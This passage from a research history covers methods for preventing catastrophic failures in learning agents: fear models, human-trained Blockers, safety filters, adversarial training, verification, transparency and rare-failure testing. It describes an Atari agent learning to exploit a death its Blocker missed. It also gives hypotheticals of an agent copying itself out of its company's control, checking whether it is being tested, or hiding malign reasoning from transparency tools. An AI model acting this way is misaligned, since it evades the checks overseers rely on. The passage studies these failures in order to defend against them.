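*Online Learning 3*, which Carey posted about two weeks later, drops the known distribution and the separate exploration phase. An opponent sets the rewards and risks at every step, after seeing how likely the learner is to choose each arm. The learner picks an arm, then tosses a coin whose bias it chooses. On heads, it only tests the arm, seeing the reward and risk but earning nothing. On tails, it uses the arm for real and sees neither. When the risk seems unacceptable, the learner makes heads certain, so it never uses that arm for real.

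The learner's regret is how far it falls behind the best single arm. Over $T$ steps, both the regret and the number of tests grow in proportion to $T^{5/6}$, and neither depends on $\tau$. Ignoring constant factors, $T^{5/6}$ is 10% of the steps when $T$ is a million and 1% when $T$ is a trillion. Instead of the guess about dangerous inputs, the learner needs estimates of how often to test each arm. No estimate can be too low, and their total can be too high by at most a constant factor. As before, some arm must be free of risk. For many systems that arm can be doing nothing, but a self-driving car in traffic can't safely do nothing.

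### Asking for help or declining to act

Later theorists confirmed that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss. An agent that can't tell them apart in advance can only guess. In Christiano's model, the oracle gives the agent this information in advance.

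Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, gave the agent a mentor that it may consult while acting. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. In general, an agent must keep asking for help at a constant rate forever or it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, and the agent can apply what it learns about one input to similar ones, then both the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help shrink toward zero over time.

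Liaw and Plaut studied an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act, for a payoff of zero. It starts with a policy that works on familiar inputs and whose payoff changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between inputs. The agent can therefore lose at most $Ld$ by acting on an input at distance $d$ from the familiar ones, so it can try nearby inputs with little risk and learn from the results. When inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the agent's average regret per step shrinks toward zero. If every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would give a positive payoff. The bound on regret also grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it is most useful for systems with only a few sensor readings.

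## 2016–2018: Human blockers and learned catastrophe detectors

The learners that Christiano and Carey described could rehearse catastrophes before acting in the world, but most reinforcement learning agents of the time had to cause a catastrophe before they could learn to avoid it. Between 2016 and 2018, two groups of researchers paired these agents with a second network that learned to recognize danger. One group used the network's output to lower the agent's reward, and the other used it to stop the agent's actions.

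### Why agents repeat catastrophes

An agent may cause a catastrophe many times without learning to avoid it permanently. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring. Even in toy environments, a DQN could cause thousands of catastrophes before it learned to avoid them, and it could start causing them again at any point while training continued. They named this the Sisyphean curse, after the king in Greek myth who must push the same boulder uphill forever.

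The agent brings the problem on itself, through a distributional shift in its own training data:

1. The agent causes catastrophes, trains on them and learns a safe policy.
2. The safe policy produces new experience that contains almost no catastrophes.
3. The network trains on the new experience. Each update also changes its estimates for dangerous states, and few examples of danger remain to correct them. Eventually a dangerous action looks attractive again.

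An agent that trains only on its most recent million steps can forget the catastrophes it caused early in training. If it causes 500 catastrophes in its first 100,000 steps and then acts safely for a million more, its training data no longer contain any catastrophes. Keeping all past experience only slows the forgetting, because after 100 million steps just five in every million examples would be catastrophes. An agent that kept a separate table entry for every state would not forget, since changing one entry leaves the others alone, but no table could hold every possible camera image.

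### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues added a "fear model" $F$, a network that estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. If the fear radius is 5 and a catastrophe happens on step 50, the last five states go on a list of dangerous states and the first 45 go on a list of safe ones. They always train the fear model on equal numbers of states from each list, so its training data still includes dangerous states after the agent has stopped causing catastrophes.

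The DQN then learns to predict

$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the action just taken, $s'$ is the resulting state, and the middle term is the DQN's estimate of the most reward it can get from there. The fear factor $\lambda$ scales the penalty. If $r=1$, the estimate is 10 and $\lambda=20$, the target is 10.8 for a state with a 1% chance of catastrophe and −1 for one with a 60% chance.

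A penalty like this could steer an agent away from the best policy. Lipton and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same if it never comes within the fear radius of a catastrophe, the agent always recognizes a catastrophe once it has happened, and the fear model outputs exactly zero for every safe state. Many tasks violate the first condition. For example, a driver on a narrow mountain road is always within a few seconds of the edge. A small fear radius didn't help either, because the fear model then reacted too late for the agent to avoid the catastrophe. The method often worked best with a radius wider than prior knowledge of the task suggested.

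DQNs with intrinsic fear solved two simple environments: Adventure Seeker, which has only two actions and which the researchers designed to expose the Sisyphean curse, and Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They also did better than ordinary DQNs in the Atari games Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway. The fear model learns only from catastrophes that have already happened, so it can make repeats less likely but can't prevent the first one.

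### A person who blocks actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train agents without a single catastrophe. They let a human overseer decide what counted, defining a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Their scheme, human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), has three phases:

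1. A person watches every action the agent proposes. If an action is catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its reward. The program records each state and action and whether the person blocked it.
2. Training pauses while a classifier, the Blocker, learns from these records to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker takes over for good, and the agent continues learning at full speed.

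The Blocker scores each proposed action and blocks those above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues set the threshold low enough to catch the recorded catastrophes, accepting that the Blocker would also stop some safe actions. Two of the researchers acted as overseers for four to four and a half hours per game, and the Blocker then screened the agent's actions for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | No oversight | With HIRL |
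|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | More than 10,000 catastrophes, about one per 200 frames | About one per 10,000 frames |

All of these catastrophes can be avoided at the last moment. In Pong, the overseer only has to move the paddle up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Preventing the loss of a point would be much harder, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a talk on the same experiments, Evans gave another example, a truck speeding on a slippery road. He suggested that overseers block actions well before they become dangerous, which leaves room for human error and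 may give the Blocker a simpler rule to learn.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty for catastrophes but were not blocked after the initial human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could score in a game. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than those without oversight, but never stopped causing them. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm shrank every reward and penalty to one point, so the penalty for a catastrophe was no larger than the reward for an ordinary success.

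To find out why the catastrophes continued in Pong, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues counted how often an agent under HIRL attempted one. While it was still learning, it made about 12 attempts per 1,000 games. Removing the randomness from its choices raised the rate to 79. With learning switched off, the rate fell to 3, or to zero if its choices were also not random. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%. This is good evidence that forgetting was responsible. The Blocker avoids the problem because it stops training before it takes over from the human, as they explained in a shorter version of *Trial without Error* (2018).

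The Pong Blocker also worked on agents whose actions it had not learned from, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Evans reported that the Blocker correctly blocked downward moves even when the paddle was closer to the zone than in any of its training examples. It also unnecessarily blocked most upward moves there.

### An agent that got past its Blocker

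In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that collects seed while a coyote chases it. Agents often learn to die on purpose at a precise moment, because this lets them repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the harder second level. An agent can therefore earn extra points if it finds a death that the Blocker fails to recognize.

This happened with an early version of the Blocker. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent began running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. That position looks different from the rest of the level, which is presumably why the Blocker missed it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

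Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames that the Blocker had trained on and found mistakes in the labels. After they spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Careless labeling had therefore caused much of the failure, but even the lower rate would mean about 1,000 deaths in ten million frames.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 equally likely ways to die, and its Blocker misses one of them. At first, the Blocker stops 99.9% of the agent's fatal attempts. The agent loses points for each attempt the Blocker stops and gains points for the one it misses, so training steers the agent away from the other 999 and toward that one. Eventually the Blocker stops almost none of the fatal attempts, although it has not changed. Its accuracy on the agent's early behavior was an average-case measure, and learning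 led the agent to the worst case.

In Road Runner, the agent acted as Christiano's adversary, and the Blocker was its target. Pong was an easier test because the agent gained nothing by getting past the Blocker, and even the agent that had once been rewarded for catastrophes now received a penalty for each blocked attempt. One response is to have people look for a detector's mistakes before an agent can find them, as researchers later did with a classifier for injuries in stories. The problem also appeared later in language models, which can learn to exploit the models that score them in training.

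### The cost of human oversight

The experiments needed only a few hours of human attention because the catastrophes were simple and came early. To estimate the cost for harder environments, Saunders and colleagues used the formula

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $C$ is the time a person spends watching, $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophe examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe among them. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the Blocker needed 120 examples, and one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe. The total is 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 16,000 seconds, which is 4.4 hours.

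The ratio $\rho$ was low because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had mostly learned to avoid them, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, the overseer would have needed 9.6 million seconds, or more than 330 eight-hour working days, to collect the same 120 examples and teach the Blocker one simple rule. A safer agent takes longer to oversee because the overseer has to wait for mistakes to label.

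Overseeing an agent takes even more human time when catastrophes happen only late in a task. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. At the speed of the Pong overseer, it would take about two and a half years without a break.

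An agent that seeks out catastrophes while the overseer is watching could reduce the human time required. If one observation in ten were an attempted catastrophe, the overseer could collect 120 examples of catastrophes in 16 minutes, although the Blocker would also need enough examples of safe behavior. An agent that learns faster can help if it reaches the dangerous parts of a task sooner, but it may also stop making useful mistakes sooner.

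Another way is to call the person only when the agent is about to enter an unfamiliar situation. The program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, so it needs the same near-perfect reliability as the Blocker. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders acknowledged that in many domains people might not be able to hand over completely to a Blocker. He still thought the work illustrated the useful principle that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one.

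### Later safety filters

Later researchers often called such a detector a safety filter. They still had an agent propose actions and a separate model that could overrule it, but they made the model more cautious or let it look further ahead. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trained a deliberately pessimistic estimate of danger and proved an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe in each round of training. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) kept a Blocker that imitates a person, but used several copies of it to measure its uncertainty and checked several imagined steps ahead, which can reveal some catastrophes while they can still be avoided.

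Agents still had trouble avoiding catastrophes in unfamiliar environments. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* reports that a learned blocker reduced catastrophes in small grids the agent had not seen before, but that it probably also blocked too many safe moves. In a harder platform game, where an agent that jumps toward lava can't turn back in midair, combining five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. Disagreement among the agents helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, so a person could be called, though perhaps not in time to prevent it.

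Some safety filters use a learned model to predict what will happen, and those predictions can be wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of two forbidden regions. For a path into that region, the filter's model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. They therefore treat any prediction as a failure if several models disagree about it too much. They calibrate the limit on disagreement so that familiar situations will usually pass, but this does not guarantee that the filter will catch a given share of unfamiliar dangers.

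Some researchers changed the agent as well as the detector. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) proposes repairing both whenever a search finds a new failure, so that the detector learns from the cases it missed. An agent whose dangerous actions are blocked rarely visits dangerous states, so it learns little about them. To address this, *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) has the agent imitate the filter's decisions in artificial dangerous states, without carrying out any of the actions.

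Cautious filters can still block safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proves that when a filter's internal representation groups safe and unsafe actions together, the filter can't accept the safe ones without also accepting unsafe ones. A representation trained specifically for safety grouped them together less, so its filter refused fewer safe actions and the robot reached more of its goals.

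Automation has also reduced the work of human overseers on some robot tasks. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a program to decide when a robot arm needs help and which of two automated helpers should provide it. Across five tasks, the human intervention rate averaged 0.77%, compared with 54% for a method that relies on a human operator, and the arm succeeded more often. The researchers still kept a person ready to take over if something went wrong.

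## 2018–2019: Adversarial training, verification and transparency as a programme

Blockers and fear models learn from catastrophes that have already happened or that a person stopped at the last moment. In his February 2018 essay *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*, Christiano asked how developers could train a model that never fails catastrophically, even on inputs nobody has seen. He discussed adversarial training, verification (proving that no input in a given set makes a model break a stated rule) and transparency (understanding a model by examining its internal computation). None was new, and he wrote as an outsider to all three fields. He took up the subject because he thought worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that alignment might prove impossible for AI built with methods like those of the time.

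DeepMind's November 2018 research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also lists testing, interpretability and formal verification among five ways to give users evidence that an agent is aligned. Christiano hoped for something closer to a guarantee. When Christiano reposted his essay in early 2019, Rohin Shah doubted that any of the three techniques could provide a guarantee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had objected in 2018 to a more basic assumption.

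### Malign and benign failures

Christiano concentrated on malign failures, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal. He set aside benign failures, in which a system that can't handle a situation acts erratically or lets an outside attacker exploit it.

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's servers reads a corrupted log file. If the file confuses the agent into deleting a customer database, the failure is benign. If the agent concludes from the corruption that nobody is monitoring it and copies itself to a machine outside the company's control, the failure is malign.

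Christiano compared benign failures to security holes, and accepted that they could threaten human survival in a sufficiently dangerous situation, just as human incompetence could. But he thought eliminating them in the worst case was neither possible nor necessary. The confusion behind them doesn't consistently favor one outcome, whereas malign failures consistently favor whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they fail. Malign failures also seemed to him less likely, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case.

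Some failures are hard to classify. A system might predict what a person wants and then search all possible strategies for the one that best fits its prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the system applies all its intelligence to the wrong goal, so a small error of competence has a malign result. Christiano hoped to separate errors of competence from malign failures more cleanly by training systems to be corrigible, so that people could correct a wrong guess before it did much harm. He called this hope "highly speculative".

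The narrower aim also allows a wide margin for error. In a 2018 online discussion of his research plans, Christiano said he wanted a model that never causes a failure nobody could recover from, even in the lab. Such a model can refuse anything close to irreversible harm, so it doesn't need to match human judgment exactly. One critic replied that an AI doing something as important as helping to prevent nuclear war can't treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate matter, because it is part of all the AI's reasoning. Splitting the work into small decisions and taking votes protects against independent mistakes, but not against many copies making the same mistake. The critic's objection is strongest where every option is dangerous. Carey's learners had the same limitation, since they needed at least one harmless policy.

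### A stronger overseer

Christiano wanted the overseer, like the oracle in his 2016 model, to be more capable than the system it judges. He thought adversarial training, verification and transparency were all much more likely to work that way. He suspected that other researchers were pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined an overseer less capable than the system.

People alone can't fill this role for the hardest tasks. OpenAI gives the examples of designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of a large computer network's security. Christiano's proposed solution, iterated amplification, builds a stronger overseer from copies of a weaker model:

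1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The team is slower than a single copy but more capable.
2. Developers train a new, faster model, using the team's judgments as feedback. This step is called distillation.
3. Copies of the new model join the person in a stronger team, and the process repeats.

Distillation could produce a model that does well on average but is malign on rare inputs, so each round needs some check on the worst case. A commenter pointed out that the team testing the model is itself guaranteed to perform well only on average. Christiano answered that the team can make many attempts to find an input on which the new model behaves malignly. If each attempt usually succeeds when such an input exists, many independent attempts are very unlikely to all fail. A tester that is reliable on average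 could therefore support a claim about the worst case.

The commenter replied that the attempts might not be independent, and that the team might be good at testing every model except the current one. Christiano proposed to keep training the team on the current model, so that persistent failure would count as poor average performance. But an unsuccessful search looks the same whether the model is safe or the team is failing, so someone still has to judge whether the team searched well. Christiano wanted the amplified team to grade samples of the smaller steps in its own search. That works only if each step is easy enough to learn, and he acknowledged that arranging this was the main difficulty.

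### Making the adversary's job easier

However long an adversary searches, it will probably miss some failures. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A year's search would then find 24 failures, and a thousand times as much searching would find only ten more. If the system's use in the world amounted to a search a million times larger still, it would expose another 20. More testing helps so little that Christiano looked for ways to make each failure easier to find:

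- Transparency tools can direct the adversary toward likely failures.
- The adversary can also win by making the model think in a way that looks likely to cause a catastrophe under other conditions.
- Methods from verification can guide the search and enlarge the set of permitted attacks.
- The adversary can control part of the model's internal computation directly, without finding an input that has the same effect.
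- Developers can simplify what the model observes, so that the adversary has less to fake.
- Amplification can make the adversary itself more capable.

An adversary that manipulates a model's internal computation needs limits, because one that could set every internal value could make any model output anything, and its success would not be evidence of a flaw in the model. It should be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but little more. Latent adversarial training later developed this idea.

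In the 2018 discussion, Christiano set much the same condition as for his red teams. The adversary must be much more likely to find a dangerous input in training than the model is to meet one in use. One way to achieve this is to have the adversary look for something easier to find than a catastrophe, such as any situation in which the model fails to shut down a malicious scheme it has already started.

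Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, objected that developers must find every way an agent could fail, because missing even one could lead to a catastrophe. He thought an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but that it would be very hard to know whether it had. Christiano's condition does not answer this objection, because developers can't measure how likely their adversary is to find a failure they have never seen. They can plant known failures in a model and count how many the adversary finds, but natural ones may be harder to find.

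One such obstacle, which Christiano knew about, is that a model can check for a condition that is easy to recognize but practically impossible for an adversary to produce. His response, which he developed in 2019 using the number RSA-2048 as an example, was to let the adversary describe such an input without constructing it. He also thought adversarial training might settle slowly or never, but he considered these problems less likely to be fatal.

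### Proving safety without a written rule

A proof can cover every input in a set, including those an adversary would never find. But it is extremely hard to prove anything about a network complex enough to be useful, or even to state what should be proved.

Christiano thought the complexity might be manageable, because developers can train a model to be easier to verify and can choose a property that it satisfies by a wide margin. Suppose a danger score above 100 counts as a catastrophe, and a proof method can only prove an upper bound three times the model's true maximum. If that maximum is 20, the method proves a bound of 60 and the model passes. A model with a maximum of 90 is also safe, but the method can only prove a bound of 270, so it fails. Other researchers were computing such bounds for neural networks at the time.

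The lack of a specification looked more serious, since nobody can write down a formal definition of acceptable behavior. One of Christiano's three partial solutions was to train a model of the overseer and use it as the specification. The model never has to run in real time, so it can be far slower than the system it checks, and verification could then turn a slow, reliable model into a fast one. However, developers would still need some way to know that the slow model was reliable.

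Amplification might supply that knowledge. If developers trust a model of one person's judgment, they can also trust a model of a team built from it. They could then verify each new model against the team from the previous round. The first round has no earlier team to check against, so there they might restrict the questions, use a weaker model, or replace the person with a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules.

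His third idea was to do without a specification and treat a proof that no input causes a failure as the counterpart of an adversary's failed search for one. A system with 30 yes-or-no sensors, for example, can receive about a billion different inputs. The most direct proof that none of them causes a failure is a list of all billion with the system's safe response to each, and every additional sensor doubles the length of that list.

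Proof systems can shorten the list of cases to check by allowing for attacks that could never happen. For example, if part of a program computes $x+(1-x)$, where $x$ is a reading between 0 and 1, the answer is always 1. Interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each term, here 0 to 1, so it gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. In effect, it lets the adversary give $x$ two different values at once. If the program is safe for every sum in that range, this short calculation proves it safe for every possible reading. The method raises a false alarm if the program is safe when the sum is 1 but would be unsafe if it were 2.

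Stronger proof systems permit other impossible attacks. A proof in first-order logic, for example, has to rule out a failure in every mathematical structure that satisfies its axioms, not just in the one its author has in mind. Christiano proposed starting with an overseer who can recognize catastrophes and extending that judgment to these impossible attacks. Developers could then train an adversary to find them. Finding none would be statistical evidence of safety rather than a proof. Shah said he could think of some ways to use such a checker, but didn't understand the specific method Christiano had in mind.

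Shah thought that verification as a whole would fail for lack of a specification unless developers combined it with other methods. Using one model to verify another might work in theory, but most verification techniques consult the specification freely, and consulting an amplified overseer would take a lot of resources. Christiano replied in the comments that the overseer would need only somewhat more resources to run than the model, so verification should need only somewhat more too. Shah answered that he was more worried about the number of consultations, which he expected to be orders of magnitude larger than in training and to grow with the complexity of the environment.

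Christiano said this need not be true if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task takes almost all of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that the resources required were not a clear obstruction. His objection about the specification is harder to answer. In the 2018 discussion, Christiano suggested the property that a model never picks actions well optimized to break its own training process. Many models might satisfy it, but nobody had translated it into a rule that a prover could check.

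### Looking inside the model

Christiano explained the case for transparency with an example. Suppose aliens simulate human evolution to produce a mathematician, then take some people out of the simulation and train them to solve alien problems. After a few generations of selection, everyone solves the problems faithfully. The aliens might conclude from behavior alone that people always will. If they could read minds, they might discover that people solve the problems only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

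He thought that transparency would work better on malign failures than on benign ones. Training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, makes a computation intelligent only if it affects performance in training. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it must use computation that also runs in training, though conditions there don't yet lead it to do harm. Developers could therefore look for that computation while the model handles ordinary training examples. A benign failure, such as a gap in the model's knowledge, might not be detectable this way.

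Shah first took this to assume that AI systems won't generalize well beyond their training data, and was not confident that this would hold for general intelligence. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming this. He said a model may act intelligently in new situations, but the machinery it uses must have developed by doing something useful in training. Shah accepted the clarification. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the danger would be easy to see. A model constantly uses its planning ability for legitimate work, and the only sign of a malign goal might be a brief check for whether conditions have changed.

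Another participant in the 2018 discussion described an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on good behavior and 1% on working out whether it is still being tested. The participant argued that the agent could hide that 1% in so many ways that developers would need to understand the agent completely to find it. Christiano proposed giving the adversary access to the agent's parameters and internal activity. If the agent can use 1% of its computation to recognize an opportunity to misbehave, the adversary might use the same computation to construct one. He also pointed out that developers can look for an agent's efforts to hide its reasoning.

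Shah's remaining objection was that developers probably can't guarantee that their tools will show every failure in a form they understand. Later interpretability research has mostly had more modest goals. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that understanding what a model is thinking could speed up searches for worrying behavior. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recommends problems that researchers can test on current models, such as steering a model so that it doesn't think it is being tested. Both uses would help the adversary in Christiano's scheme without guaranteeing that it finds every failure.

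### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky doubted that gradient descent can produce what any of these plans require. In his view, training a capable system on some loss produces a system that only partly minimizes it. The system also has "weird squiggles", departures from the intended behavior on inputs that look ordinary, like the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers. He argued that powerful optimization produces unusual inputs, so a capable system would expose its own flaws. He did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them.

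He also objected that training for corrigibility was like making a superintelligence believe that 51 is prime while leaving it otherwise competent. Such a mind may be possible, but almost everything else it learned would conflict with the belief, and he thought that deference to people would be similarly unstable as a system became more intelligent. He noted that natural selection favored reproduction, yet produced people who do not defer to that goal.

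Christiano replied that errors on unusual inputs are tolerable if developers can keep retraining on the inputs the system encounters. The danger, he argued, is a rare error that leads the model to dismantle the mechanism that would have corrected it. Any of the many models that never make that kind of error would be enough, so developers don't have to match a complicated target exactly. On adversarial examples, he guessed that classifying every altered image correctly takes a larger network than classifying most of them, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

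Some later evidence counts against Christiano's guess. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* observes that safety researchers often expected robustness to improve naturally as systems became more capable and general, and argues that robustness may continue to lag behind average performance. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself, which is a form of adversarial training, and still lost to a much weaker attacker. This test is not decisive, because a copy of a program shares its blind spots, and Christiano wanted a stronger adversary that could also examine the model's internals.

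The two sides did not resolve the disagreement. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, Christiano said that adversarial training "seems close to working" and that researchers at MIRI thought it missed the essence of the problem. He wanted to know how they had identified that essence when hardly any proposed solutions had failed. He also thought people could probably breed a docile, friendly animal slightly smarter than themselves, which could then help with the next generation. By his account, MIRI doubted the animal would stay friendly after a radical change in its intelligence or situation.

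MIRI remained pessimistic. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) argues that AI able to automate large scientific projects would pursue unintended and catastrophic goals if developers built it with current methods.

### Training against what transparency reveals

Transparency and adversarial training seem to work well together, because developers who see how a model might fail can create examples of that failure and train the model on them. Christiano warned that repeating this many times could remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't.

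This could happen even with a good tool. Suppose only one in 10,000 of the models that a training process might produce is safe, and a transparency tool passes every safe model and catches 99% of malign ones. Out of 10,000 models, the tool would pass the safe one and about 100 malign ones. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will need about 100 attempts, and the model that passes has a 99% chance of being malign. If half of all models were safe, that chance would be only 1%. Rejecting one or two models is therefore useful, but having to reject dozens suggests that something is wrong with the training process.

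Gradient descent may make the problem worse because it changes the model in whatever direction lowers the loss, rather than choosing among finished models at random. If the loss includes a penalty for bad reasoning that the tool detects, training can lower the penalty either by removing that reasoning or by changing it into a form the tool misses. Christiano therefore advised developers to use this approach only if they had great faith in their methods. He advised others to treat a single potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

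Some AI safety researchers now call using interpretability tools in training "the most forbidden technique", and in early 2026 some of them criticized the company Goodfire for investing in it. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026) describes it as a normal area of research that several safety groups have worked on. The post leaves open whether developers should use such methods on the most advanced models, but argues that failing to do the research needed to find out would be a clear mistake. One proposed safeguard is to evaluate a copy of the model saved before this training, since the tools might no longer detect the same problems in the trained version.

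## 2018–2019: Searching for rare failures and proving their absence

While Christiano was considering how to make future AI systems reliable, researchers at DeepMind were testing related ideas on image classifiers and simulated robots. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues summed up this work in a March 2019 post, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*. They defined a specification as a relationship that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs, and a bug as any behavior that departs from it. They wanted to search for inputs that violate a specification, train networks to satisfy it, and prove that no input in a given set violates it.

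Searches and proofs err in opposite directions. A search that misses failures makes a model look safer than it is. DeepMind's proof method was "sound but incomplete", meaning that anything it proved was true, but it could fail to prove that a safe model was safe.

In one experiment, agents navigated mazes as well as humans on average, but a basic search found some very simple mazes in which they failed completely. Randomly chosen mazes almost never revealed these failures.

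### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for rare failures in reinforcement learning agents. Running an agent is slow, but generating a starting situation for it takes almost no time. A tester who could recognize dangerous situations could therefore run the agent only on those. A network could learn to recognize them from examples of failure, but a good agent fails so rarely that there are very few examples.

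Uesato and colleagues got their examples from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent:

1. During training, they recorded each starting situation, how far training had progressed, how much randomness the agent was using to explore, and whether it failed.
2. They trained a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. They drew a batch of random starting situations and picked the one with the highest predicted probability.
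4. They ran the final agent from that situation. If it didn't fail, they drew a new batch.

The predictor can greatly overestimate how often the final agent fails and still be useful, because the search only uses it to rank situations by how likely the agent is to fail. If the final agent is a thousand times less likely to fail than an early version in every situation, the ranking is the same for both.

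They tested the method on two tasks, with five agents for each. In the driving task, a simulated car had to get around a randomly generated track, and hitting a wall counted as a catastrophe. In the humanoid task, a simulated body had to stay standing from a random starting pose, and falling counted as a catastrophe.

| Median results | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 episodes | 1 in 110,000 episodes |
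| Episodes needed to find a failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes compared with random testing | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time to find a failure by random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Extra time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Each humanoid agent had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. Random testing would need more episodes than that for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, so a developer could test an agent for as many episodes as it had trained and still see no falls.

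A simpler method is to retest the final agent on the situations where it failed during training. For the humanoid, finding a failure this way usually took about 10,000 episodes. But the method found no failures in one of the five agents, which had learned to handle all of those situations while still failing in others.

### Estimating how often an agent fails

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate failure rates. As in Taylor's method for bandits, they tested dangerous situations more often than they naturally occur, then corrected for this. They drew situations at random and tested each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure, which gives the most precise estimate if the predictor is right.

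Suppose one pose in a thousand is awkward, and the predicted probability of a fall is 1% for awkward poses and one in a million for ordinary ones. The square roots of these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.001, so about 9% of the accepted poses are awkward. That is about 90 times their natural share, so each fall from an awkward pose counts as one ninetieth of a fall.

Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, required 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 under random testing. For driving, it required 750 instead of 11,000. Later researchers have also tried to estimate the rates of rare failures in language models.

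Better estimates also help developers choose which version of an agent to use. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. With the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select on average. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

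### When the predictor fails

The method works only if the final agent fails in situations like those where earlier versions failed. If it fails in new ways, the predictor may rate dangerous situations as safe and steer testing away from them. The estimated failure rate will then often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggested also running random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing, but these too are unlikely to find a very rare failure.

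The estimates were accurate in both tasks, which is good evidence that the predictor had not overlooked a major type of failure. However, every starting situation came from the training distribution, so the results don't show how the agents would cope with distributional shift. The method would also be little help against deceptive alignment, because a model that behaved well throughout training would leave no failures for the predictor to learn from.

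### Interval bounds in a small network

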